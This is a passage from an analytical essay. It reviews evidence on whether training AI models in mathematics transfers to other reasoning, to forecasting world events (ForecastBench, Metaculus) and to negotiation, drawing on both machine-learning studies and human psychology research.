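The paper gives 79.6 and 68.6 for those two copies, instead of 84 and 86. The paper's figures match a simpler calculation, which divides the average gain in percentage points by the gain in mathematics and is less sensitive to low starting scores. For the reinforcement learning copy, this calculation gives 36 percent for other reasoning without ACPBench and 15 percent for non-reasoning without CoQA. Some transfer remains on either measure, but much less than in the headline figures.

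There are good reasons to doubt the two large gains. ACPBench questions are multiple choice, and the original model scored 10.7 percent, which is lower than random guessing would be expected to score even with nine options per question. It was probably failing to answer in the required format. After further training, all three copies scored between 65 and 70 percent, so almost any further training may have fixed the problem.

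CoQA scores also seem to depend on how a model writes its answers. The finished version of Qwen3-14B, which its developer trained for general use, scored 44.1 with thinking off and 2.6 with thinking on, though its knowledge was the same both times. The reinforcement learning copy may therefore have learned to give answers that the scoring program accepts, without getting much better at understanding passages.

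The gains in science and programming are more convincing. Training only on mathematics problems raised the score by 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 11 on LiveCodeBench. Both tests share a lot with mathematics, including long chains of steps and exact answers, so Thorndike's theory would predict this kind of transfer.

### Does drift explain the losses?

Huan and colleagues think imitation does harm because it disturbs what a model already knows. As a model reads a question, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which later layers use to choose the next word. The researchers reduced these lists to two dimensions and measured "drift", which is how far their average position moved during training.

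On mathematics questions, the average drift was 8.5 for the reinforcement learning copy and about 20 for the imitating copies. The reinforcement learning copy's wording also changed less. The researchers checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word or part of a word in text written by each copy. On average, the rank differed by about 1 place for the reinforcement learning copy and by 10.6 for the copy that had imitated solutions with thinking off.

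For example, when asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement learning copy wrote a normal one. A model trained by imitation filled more than 3,000 tokens with repetitive remarks about the instructions and never finished the email. It had learned to deliberate over mathematics problems and did the same here, though a few polite sentences would have been enough.

A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly makes the model more likely to do things it could already do. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's style, word by word, including words irrelevant to getting the right answer.

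But drift only partly explains the scores. On non-reasoning tasks, the reinforcement learning copy drifted by 36.9 and the copy that imitated with thinking on drifted by 38.2, yet their average scores on those tasks were 53 and 21. DAPO-Qwen-32B drifted by only 1.1 on such tasks and still got worse at all of them. Researchers could test the explanation properly by limiting drift during imitation and checking whether the losses disappear.

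### Long and short solutions

The length of the solutions a model learns from also matters. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the belief that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning. The human evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, but the paper's experiments with models are more informative.

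They first trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small model, on a mixture of ordinary conversations and short mathematical solutions. Scores on simple word problems rose from 40.7 to about 70. But compared with a copy trained on conversations alone, each got worse at six of eight general reasoning tests. (The paper's text puts the losses at seven and eight, but its published scores show six for each copy.)

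Training on long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO is a version of the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that was trained on only 817 mathematics examples, with solutions that included checks and second attempts. It did better than the original on all six of Zhou and colleagues' general tests. On logic puzzles that involve working out from clues who lives in which house, LIMO scored 44.5 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for the original.

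LIMO also wrote longer answers, averaging about 2,300 tokens on one set of logic questions, compared with about 410 before the training. To test whether length was responsible, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in the training examples of a similar model, s1.1. A model trained on the long solutions scored 73.9 on those logic questions, while one trained on the short solutions scored 59.6, below the original model's 65.4.

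Much of what carried over therefore seems to be a habit of reasoning at length, checking steps and trying other approaches. This habit would also be useful in preparing for a negotiation, but a model only needs to learn it once. The systems behind the 2026 proofs already reason at great length, so more training in mathematics might do little to strengthen the habit.

The habit also has drawbacks. Huan and colleagues found that LIMO had improved at science, programming and planning, but its scores on all four non-reasoning tasks had fallen slightly.

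The two groups disagree about some models trained with reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a method called SimpleRL raised its score on GPQA-Diamond from 39.4 to 51.0. Huan and colleagues tested what appears to be the same pair of models and found that the score fell from 37.5 to 29.3. Their estimates of the effect differ by about 20 points, which is more than most of the effects in either study. How researchers phrase the questions and extract the answers can evidently matter as much as the training.

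### Larger models and other subjects

If transfer requires a capable model, it should be easier to find in larger ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and repeated each run three times (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025). The larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, although extra size helped less above 32 billion parameters.

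The models also improved at mathematics tests they had not trained on, which is near transfer. Their scores in programming and science barely moved. On puzzles about who lives in which house, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters, whereas LIMO had improved greatly on such puzzles. The difference may be due to answer length. Tan and colleagues limited answers to about 4,000 tokens, while Huan and colleagues allowed 16,000 in their reinforcement learning run, so Tan's models had less room to learn to reason at length. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

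Another experiment found small benefits. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics alone. With standard reinforcement learning, the models' scores rose by 0.6 and 1.5 points on BBH, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, and by about 3 points on programming. Gains of this size would be easy to miss in a small study, and they are small compared with what direct training can achieve.

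For a 2025 project called Guru, Zhoujun Cheng and his colleagues assembled about 92,000 training problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table reading, each with an answer that a computer could check. They found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other subjects, but needed practice in the subject itself to improve at logic, simulation or table reading. The researchers suggested that this was because pretraining includes plenty of text about the first three subjects and little about the others.

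If that is right, training in mathematics may improve some political skills but not others. Models have read a great deal of history and diplomacy, but few published texts record a negotiation from the inside. Going by the Guru results, a model would probably have to practise bargaining to become good at it.

### From murder mysteries to mathematics

Transfer might also work in the other direction. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, trained a model on social games and then tested it on mathematics. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played characters in murder mysteries. They questioned one another, looked for clues and voted on who the killer was. The other characters won if the vote identified the killer, and otherwise the killer won.

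The researchers turned each game's single result into training examples by labelling everything a winner did as good and everything a loser did as bad. They also balanced the examples so that the model wouldn't learn mostly from whichever role won more easily. Each version of the training used 100 games.

After training on the more complicated mysteries, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 37.4 to 42.6 percent, and its score on simpler word problems rose from 55.4 to 59.4 percent. It also got slightly better at following instructions. Training on the simpler mysteries helped less. Cai and colleagues conclude that interacting with other agents teaches a model to plan and pay attention to rules, skills also used in mathematics.

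The starting score makes this conclusion doubtful. Huan and colleagues tested the same model on MATH500 before any further training and measured 72.8 percent, nearly twice the figure in *MARO*. The model could evidently solve many of the problems that Cai and colleagues marked as failures. It may have presented its answers differently or had too little space to write them. Training on the games might have taught it to follow the required format more closely. The rise of 5.2 points also amounts to only 26 of the 500 problems.

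Even solid evidence that playing murder mysteries improves mathematics would not imply that training in mathematics improves social skill. A murder mystery requires a player to keep track of evidence and contradictions, as a proof does, but also to judge who is lying, which mathematics problems give no practice in.

### Testing social skill directly

None of the benchmarks in these studies measures negotiation, persuasion or political judgement. IFEval is the closest to a test of dealing with people, but it only checks whether a model follows instructions such as putting a title in angle brackets. Only Cai and colleagues measured social skill, and they did so after social training. These experiments therefore don't show how mathematics training affects diplomacy.

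There is some evidence that reasoning training as a whole changes social behaviour. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had OpenAI's models play a game in which each player either keeps some points or puts them into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. GPT-4o shared its points 96 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, shared 20 percent of the time. In a single round, a selfish player does better by keeping the points, so o1 may have been a worse partner despite calculating better. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what mathematics contributed.

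A proper experiment would start with copies of one model whose training data is public. The researchers would give each copy a different month of training, with the same amount of computing:

- Reinforcement learning on mathematics.
- Reinforcement learning on word puzzles that need equally long reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning on bargaining games.
- No further training.

The word puzzles are an active control. If the mathematics copy later bargains better than the untrained copy but no better than the puzzle copy, the benefit probably comes from reasoning at length. If it beats the puzzle copy too, the mathematics itself has helped. If even the copy that practised bargaining does no better than the untrained copy, the tests are probably too crude to detect transfer from mathematics.

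All the copies would then take the same private social tests. The copies could forecast events that had not yet happened, bargain with people and unfamiliar models, and try to change volunteers' opinions. Before the experiment, the researchers should teach the starting model to answer in the right format, so that a jump like the one on ACPBench could not be mistaken for a new skill. They should also limit all the copies to the same length of reasoning when comparing them.

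The researchers would need about 1,600 independent games for each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in bargaining scores. More games would not correct for chance in the training itself, which affects which attempts a copy makes and which problems it sees first. Two copies can therefore turn out differently after the same training. To account for this, the researchers would have to repeat each kind of training several times and check whether the mathematics copies did better as a group.

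They would also need to run the experiment on models of several sizes, including one that can prove new theorems. The largest model in these studies had 72 billion parameters and was tested on mathematics ranging from school exercises to competition problems. Skill at that level might not transfer even if the skill behind the Riemann proof does. Only a few companies have models that can prove new theorems, so outsiders could not run the experiment without their help.

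## Forecasting world events

Unlike the experiments on transfer, forecasting tournaments measure one part of political judgement, in both people and AI systems. Most use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a ceasefire will hold and a 30 percent chance that a president will resign, and both things happen. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.7, their squares are 0.04 and 0.49, and her Brier score is the average of the squares, 0.265. Lower scores are better, so she would have done slightly better by answering 50 percent both times, which scores 0.25. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so her good forecast did not make up for the bad one.

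### Which people forecast well

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. The project put the most accurate 2 percent of them into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters.

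Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the other volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The volunteers took about two hours of tests beforehand. The researchers then chose at random who would receive training in probability and who would work in a team of about 15 people. These are the correlations with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts:

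| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (completing visual patterns) | 0.23 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | 0.15 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

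Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, explains only about 5 percent of the variance in forecasting accuracy. The link is probably stronger in the general population, because the volunteers varied less in ability. They all had a degree, and on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers they did almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pattern test was also too easy to identify exceptional people. A perfect score was only 1.4 standard deviations above the volunteers' average, so the study can't show whether a great mathematician would forecast better than someone who is merely clever.

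The low figure for numeracy is even less informative about mathematicians. The test had three questions, and between 86 and 93 percent of people got each one right, so it could hardly distinguish the volunteers from one another and could not show what advanced mathematics contributes.

The strongest predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. Frequent revisers had an advantage partly because later forecasts can use more information, such as polls published just before an election. When Mellers and her colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, this advantage disappeared, but accuracy was still linked to intelligence and political knowledge. Revising often may not be a sign of deeper insight, but someone advising a government would still need to do it.

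The best evidence of cause and effect concerns teams and training, because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments. Practice seems to help too. In the 2015 study, the correlation between fluid intelligence and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if experience partly made up for differences in ability.

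Forecasting was also a stable skill. The people who did best on the first 25 questions stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, and those who did well on one region of the world tended to do well on others. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a 2023 review found past accuracy predicted future accuracy better than intelligence or tests of knowledge did. For a government choosing a forecaster, forecasting records are therefore a better guide than mathematics prizes, and the same would apply to choosing an AI system.

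### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute has recorded AI systems' forecasts since 2024 on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it asks them 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two kinds of question, each worth half of the overall score.

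A computer program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. One market question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 people in uniform by the end of September 2025. Dataset questions favour anyone who can quickly look up how often something has happened before, whereas market questions more often concern events with few precedents.

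Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gave a 60 percent chance to something that then happened, the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70 percent has a squared error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07, while one who copied the market gets 0.

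### From a gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. This is roughly the difference between always assigning a probability of 72 percent to what happens and always assigning 68 percent. Bastani and his colleagues calculated that if progress continued at the same rate, AI would catch up with the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

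GPT-4.5's score was a weak measure of its judgement because the institute included the market's price in the question, and the model mostly repeated it. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

The superforecasters still had a clear lead in the spring. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI entrant. On the scale the institute was using by then, answering 50 percent every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

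In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and the institute could not statistically distinguish the system's overall accuracy from the superforecasters'. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

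Even the superforecasters had expected this to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports. The experts' median forecast was 2030.

### What a forecasting system adds to a language model

Cassi's system first breaks a forecasting question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It then discards results that are old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

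Combining forecasts can improve accuracy even if no individual model gets better. Suppose three models give an event a 50, 70 and 90 percent chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. The average of the three forecasts is 70 percent, which has a squared error of 0.09. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, because some of the forecasters' mistakes cancel out.

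Searching may matter more, since a model without news has to rely on what it learned in training. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the models' training, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, and one did slightly worse, although all four predate the models behind the 2026 proofs.

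ForecastBench's parity result is therefore evidence about whole systems. It doesn't show that a language model alone has a superforecaster's judgement, much less that the judgement came from training in mathematics. The comparison is still fair for anyone who just wants the better forecast, since superforecasters also read the news and use computers. The underlying models also matter a great deal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that the extra software is worth about nine months of model progress. If so, ordinary models should soon match today's specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind.

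Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) links this progress directly to mathematics. Its author, a human forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen, had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. He changed his mind once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. However, his examples of the models' advantage in forecasting mostly concern diligence. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it only when a full analysis would take too long.

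### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions, largely alone and with little chance to revise, while AI developers have kept improving their systems since. In the Good Judgment Project's own experiments, people were more accurate when they worked in teams, which supports part of this objection. The institute also admits that its statistical method for linking the old questions to the new ones becomes less reliable over time.

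A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out that comparing one model with a crowd is unfair to the model. The human score is the median of many superforecasters' answers, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the individuals behind it. This objection is weaker for Cassi, whose system combines several models.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is also weak evidence of equal accuracy. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate overall as the superforecasters, it would still have about a 41 percent chance of a result at least as unfavourable as the one in July. The data are therefore compatible with equality, but also with a modest advantage for either side. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

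The top result may also owe something to the number of entries. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to analyse, nearly all of them AI systems, and the best of so many will usually have been lucky as well as good. Cassi was not the only system to do well, though. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list of dataset questions, and luck is less likely to explain so many. But they answered many of the same questions, often with similar models, so their results are not independent.

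In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median would have done significantly better if tested alone, and luck would produce about two such results among the forecasters who were not significantly worse than the market.

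Dominus argues that these two still deserve attention because other people had singled them out three weeks before the analysis. This is a good defence of the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is a weaker defence of Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score, largely on the same questions. On the August leaderboard, Cassi had 76.6 points on market questions and the superforecasters 75.6, while copying the price that forecasters saw would have earned 70.9. (The superforecasters' figure had fallen since April only because the institute rescales it as harder questions resolve.)

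A good forecaster can fail to beat the market, because a price combines the knowledge of many people who lose money if they are wrong, and it may already include the bets of other AI systems. The same is true of the superforecasters, whose answers cover only 57 resolved market questions. But comparing the systems with the market does not show how much they work out for themselves. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of American interest rates but relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they correctly forecast a cut with 100 percent certainty. One such success is weak evidence, since a forecast of 100 percent receives the worst possible score if it is wrong.

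The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Shared, recent questions would remove most of the need for statistical adjustments to compare scores on different questions. If scores vary about as much as they did on the 57 old market questions, a true difference of 0.01 would reach twice its standard error after roughly 170 questions. Good Judgment would also like the forecasters to work in teams, answer questions that decision-makers have chosen, and revise their answers.

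### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus has tested people and AI on the same questions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old human score. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The professionals also beat the AI entrants in the tournament that ran from January to April. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, hobbyists built seven of the ten best AI entrants.

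The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and AI, with about 50 questions per season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. During the summer contest, Metaculus users put the chance of an AI winning at 15 percent, and in September one won. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

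This is stronger evidence than the ForecastBench ranking that AI can compete with good human forecasters under live conditions. But it was one contest, with so few questions that luck could have affected the top rankings, and the human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewarded entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest. An AI system can check the news on every question every day more easily than a person can, which gives it an advantage in the habit that best predicted accuracy among the Good Judgment volunteers.

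Betting also provides live evidence. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would be hard to do by luck alone, but it doesn't show how much more accurate his system's probabilities are than those of the best human forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that skilled people can also find mispriced bets, but an AI can search hundreds of markets for them each week.

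### Scores on geopolitical questions

An overall score can hide weakness on wars and diplomacy, because ForecastBench also asks about swimming records, share prices and the weather. Li, Li and Cong give separate scores by subject. These are the Brier scores for the Claude models on events after their training, without any searching:

| Model | Geopolitics | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.179 | 0.205 |
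| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.165 | 0.205 |

Three of the four models did better on geopolitics than on sports, but there were at most 34 geopolitical questions, and the newer Opus did far worse on these than the older one. A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only one in ten of the feared events happens, a forecaster who always says 10 percent scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the countries. The table therefore cannot show whether the models understand geopolitics.

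In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined how models reasoned about the Middle East war that began in February 2026. At 11 points in its first days, they gave each model only the news published up to then and asked questions whose outcomes they could check later. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. Several models' answers included the possibility that insurers could stop shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover it, even without a naval blockade. On politics, however, Google's Gemini rated British involvement much more likely than the other models did, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it, even though Britain had no warships in the Gulf.

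That pattern fits the view that AI skill is uneven, and many people in the institute's February survey expected it. But the study covers only one war, relies mainly on the researchers' interpretation of the answers, and uses models that predate the summer's results. Better evidence may come from Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents forecasts of political events by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems, so anyone can compare their accuracy as the outcomes become known.

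### What this means for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitics. If they are right about irreducible error, AI systems should catch up with skilled people and then stop improving, so we would expect a result like the one in July.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be refuted if AI clearly outperformed human teams with simple tools at geopolitical forecasting, but no test so far has made that comparison. ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup is limited to geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to say which tools count as simple. If a human team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can avoid losing by copying the AI's answer, so the prediction could hardly fail.

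The speed of the change is still a reason to doubt that progress will stop at the human level. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. He is answering Daniel Reeves, who found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on sports and film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little more can be predicted.

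Alexander replies that sports leagues match teams evenly to keep results uncertain, whereas nobody arranges world politics that way. In his figures, the best human forecasters on Metaculus improve on uninformed guesses by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with about 0.04 for sports markets. This shows that politics is more predictable than sport, but not how much AI could improve on the best human forecasters. Alexander bases his estimates of how accurate forecasts could become on analogies, such as how far AI surpassed people at chess, and doesn't present them as measurements.

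The evidence so far has not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. It would be good evidence for their view if several new generations of AI systems stayed close to the best human teams. If the systems keep improving on geopolitical questions and pull well ahead, then human skill was never near the limit of how accurately such events can be forecast.

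### Why a good forecast is not yet a policy

AI forecasters could be useful even if they are no better than the best human forecasters, because they are much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Governments have begun to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

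But most contest questions are about whether a clearly defined event will happen within weeks or months, while a government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

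A correct conditional forecast can also point to the wrong policy. Suppose that governments send peacekeepers mostly to the most dangerous conflicts:

| | Dangerous conflicts | Milder conflicts | All conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| War resumes with peacekeepers | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| War resumes without peacekeepers | 80% | 20% | 32% |

The overall figures are based on the assumption that 80 percent of conflicts with peacekeepers are dangerous, compared with 20 percent of those without. A forecaster who knew only whether peacekeepers were present would correctly predict that war is more likely to resume where they are. But a minister who relied on that forecast would decide against sending peacekeepers, even though they reduce the risk in both dangerous and less dangerous conflicts.

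An AI system could avoid this mistake by comparing similar conflicts, and it can consider many more combinations of circumstances than a human team has time for. Checking its answer is harder, because nobody sees what would have happened without the peacekeepers. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to observe the effect directly. Success would show that a system can tell causes from coincidences in a game with fixed rules, which is easier than in a real country.

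Long-term forecasts are even harder to test because the answers take decades to arrive. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. The systems may agree because they are right, or because they draw on the same history, which contains no such treaty. Forecasters who rely on the past have predicted AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

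## Negotiation and diplomacy

Unlike forecasting, negotiation succeeds only if the other side agrees. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested what makes people good negotiators. Tests of AI negotiators began only a few years ago, and some resemble real diplomacy much more closely than others.

### Dividing and trading

In the simplest negotiations, which researchers call distributive bargaining, two parties divide a fixed amount. If a seller will accept no less than $10 for a machine part and a buyer will pay no more than $35, any price in between suits both, but every extra dollar for one of them costs the other a dollar. In integrative bargaining, the parties can also increase the total by trading things they value differently.

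Suppose that an island and its mainland neighbour have to share some fishing grounds and the landing slots at an airport. To the island, all the fishing is worth 80 points and all the slots 20. To the mainland, the fishing is worth 30 and the slots 70. These are three possible agreements:

| Agreement | Island | Mainland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fishing to the island, slots to the mainland | 80 | 70 | 150 |
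| The same, but the mainland also gets a quarter of the fishing | 60 | 77.5 | 137.5 |

Both sides do much better if each takes what it values more, even though splitting everything in half looks fair. In the last row, the mainland's negotiator has also pushed for some fishing, so her side gains 7.5 points and the island loses 20.

To find the best trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about, but being candid is risky. Once the mainland admits it has little use for fish, the island can offer less for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that secrets can prevent worthwhile deals even between perfectly rational bargainers.

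### Intelligence and bargaining in people

Intelligence seems to help people find trades more than it helps them haggle. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, studied both kinds of bargaining among management students. They measured intelligence with the GMAT, a business school admission test that combines mathematics with verbal reasoning.

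In their first study, 184 pairs haggled over the price of an industrial product, with the limits of $10 and $35 from the example above. In the second, 49 pairs negotiated how freely a large store in a new shopping mall could sublet its space or change its use. The students had to invent their own terms, and 43 pairs reached an agreement. Two doctoral students who did not know the purpose of the study then rated how much each agreement was worth to the store and to the mall's developer. These were the correlations:

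| Whose GMAT score | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Buyer's gain from haggling | 0.09 |
| Seller | Seller's gain from haggling | 0.02 |
| Both mall negotiators, added together | Joint value of the agreement | 0.40 |
| Developer's negotiator | Value to the store | 0.50 |
| Developer's negotiator | Value to the developer | −0.26 |
| Store's negotiator | Value to the store | 0.07 |

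The haggling study was large enough to make a correlation above about 0.25 unlikely for either role, at least among students like these. The mall study was much smaller, with 38 pairs. It found a correlation of 0.40, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.64.

In the mall study, pairs in which both students had high scores reached the most valuable agreements, but stores tended to get better deals when the developer was more intelligent. More intelligent developers tended to do slightly worse themselves, though this link was weak enough to be due to chance. A government that sent a brilliant mathematician to such talks might get an ingenious treaty that mostly benefited the other country.

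Personality mattered more in the haggling. Extraverted (sociable, talkative) buyers did worse, with a correlation of −0.26. The average price was $18.01 when an extraverted seller faced an introverted buyer, and $23.07 when an introverted seller faced an extraverted buyer. Barry and Friedman traced this to the opening offers. Extraverts made counteroffers closer to the other person's first offer, and extraversion no longer made a difference once the researchers controlled for the early offers.

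Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled the available studies and found that intelligence, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted negotiation results, including the negotiator's own gain, the joint gain and how satisfied each side felt. Of the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, only conscientiousness predicted none of these. They concluded that researchers had long been wrong to believe that such differences hardly matter. The links between traits and results were stronger in data from real settings than in laboratory studies, so exercises with students may understate them.

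### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others. In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) compared it directly with ordinary reasoning. They had 130 people, most of them students, negotiate a job contract in pairs, one as the recruiter and the other as the employee. The contract covered eight issues, such as salary and holidays, and the researchers paid people according to the points they won. Participants also took three tests. One measured reasoning with numbers, shapes and words. In another, they watched 83 short video clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each actor was expressing. The third measured emotional intelligence more broadly.

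Negotiators' reasoning scores did not predict their own gains or the joint gain. Recruiters who were good at reading emotions reached contracts with a higher total value, but the benefit went to the employees. Similarly, recruiters gained about 0.23 standard deviations more when the employee scored one standard deviation higher on the broad emotional test.

Recruiters who scored one standard deviation higher in reasoning received ratings from the other side that were about 0.36 standard deviations higher for being cooperative and likeable. This link appeared only when the analysis also included the emotional tests, so it is weak evidence. The study was also too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.25. Schlegel and colleagues note that four earlier studies all found a small positive link between intelligence and joint gains.

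Emotional skill does not always benefit the other side. *Reading your counterpart*, by Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, reports an experiment in Singapore in which sellers who were better at recognising facial expressions created more value and also kept a larger share of it. The sellers were business students on a management course and may have cared more about winning than the people in the Swiss study.

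The ability to work across cultures may also matter for diplomats. Imai and Gelfand (2010) measured this ability in 124 American and East Asian negotiators a week before they bargained. People with higher scores were more likely to share useful information in return when they received it, which led to higher joint profit. The link held after the researchers controlled for intelligence, emotional intelligence and international experience. The exchange depended more on the lower-scoring member of each pair, so an excellent diplomat may be unable to make up for a counterpart who is poor at working across cultures.

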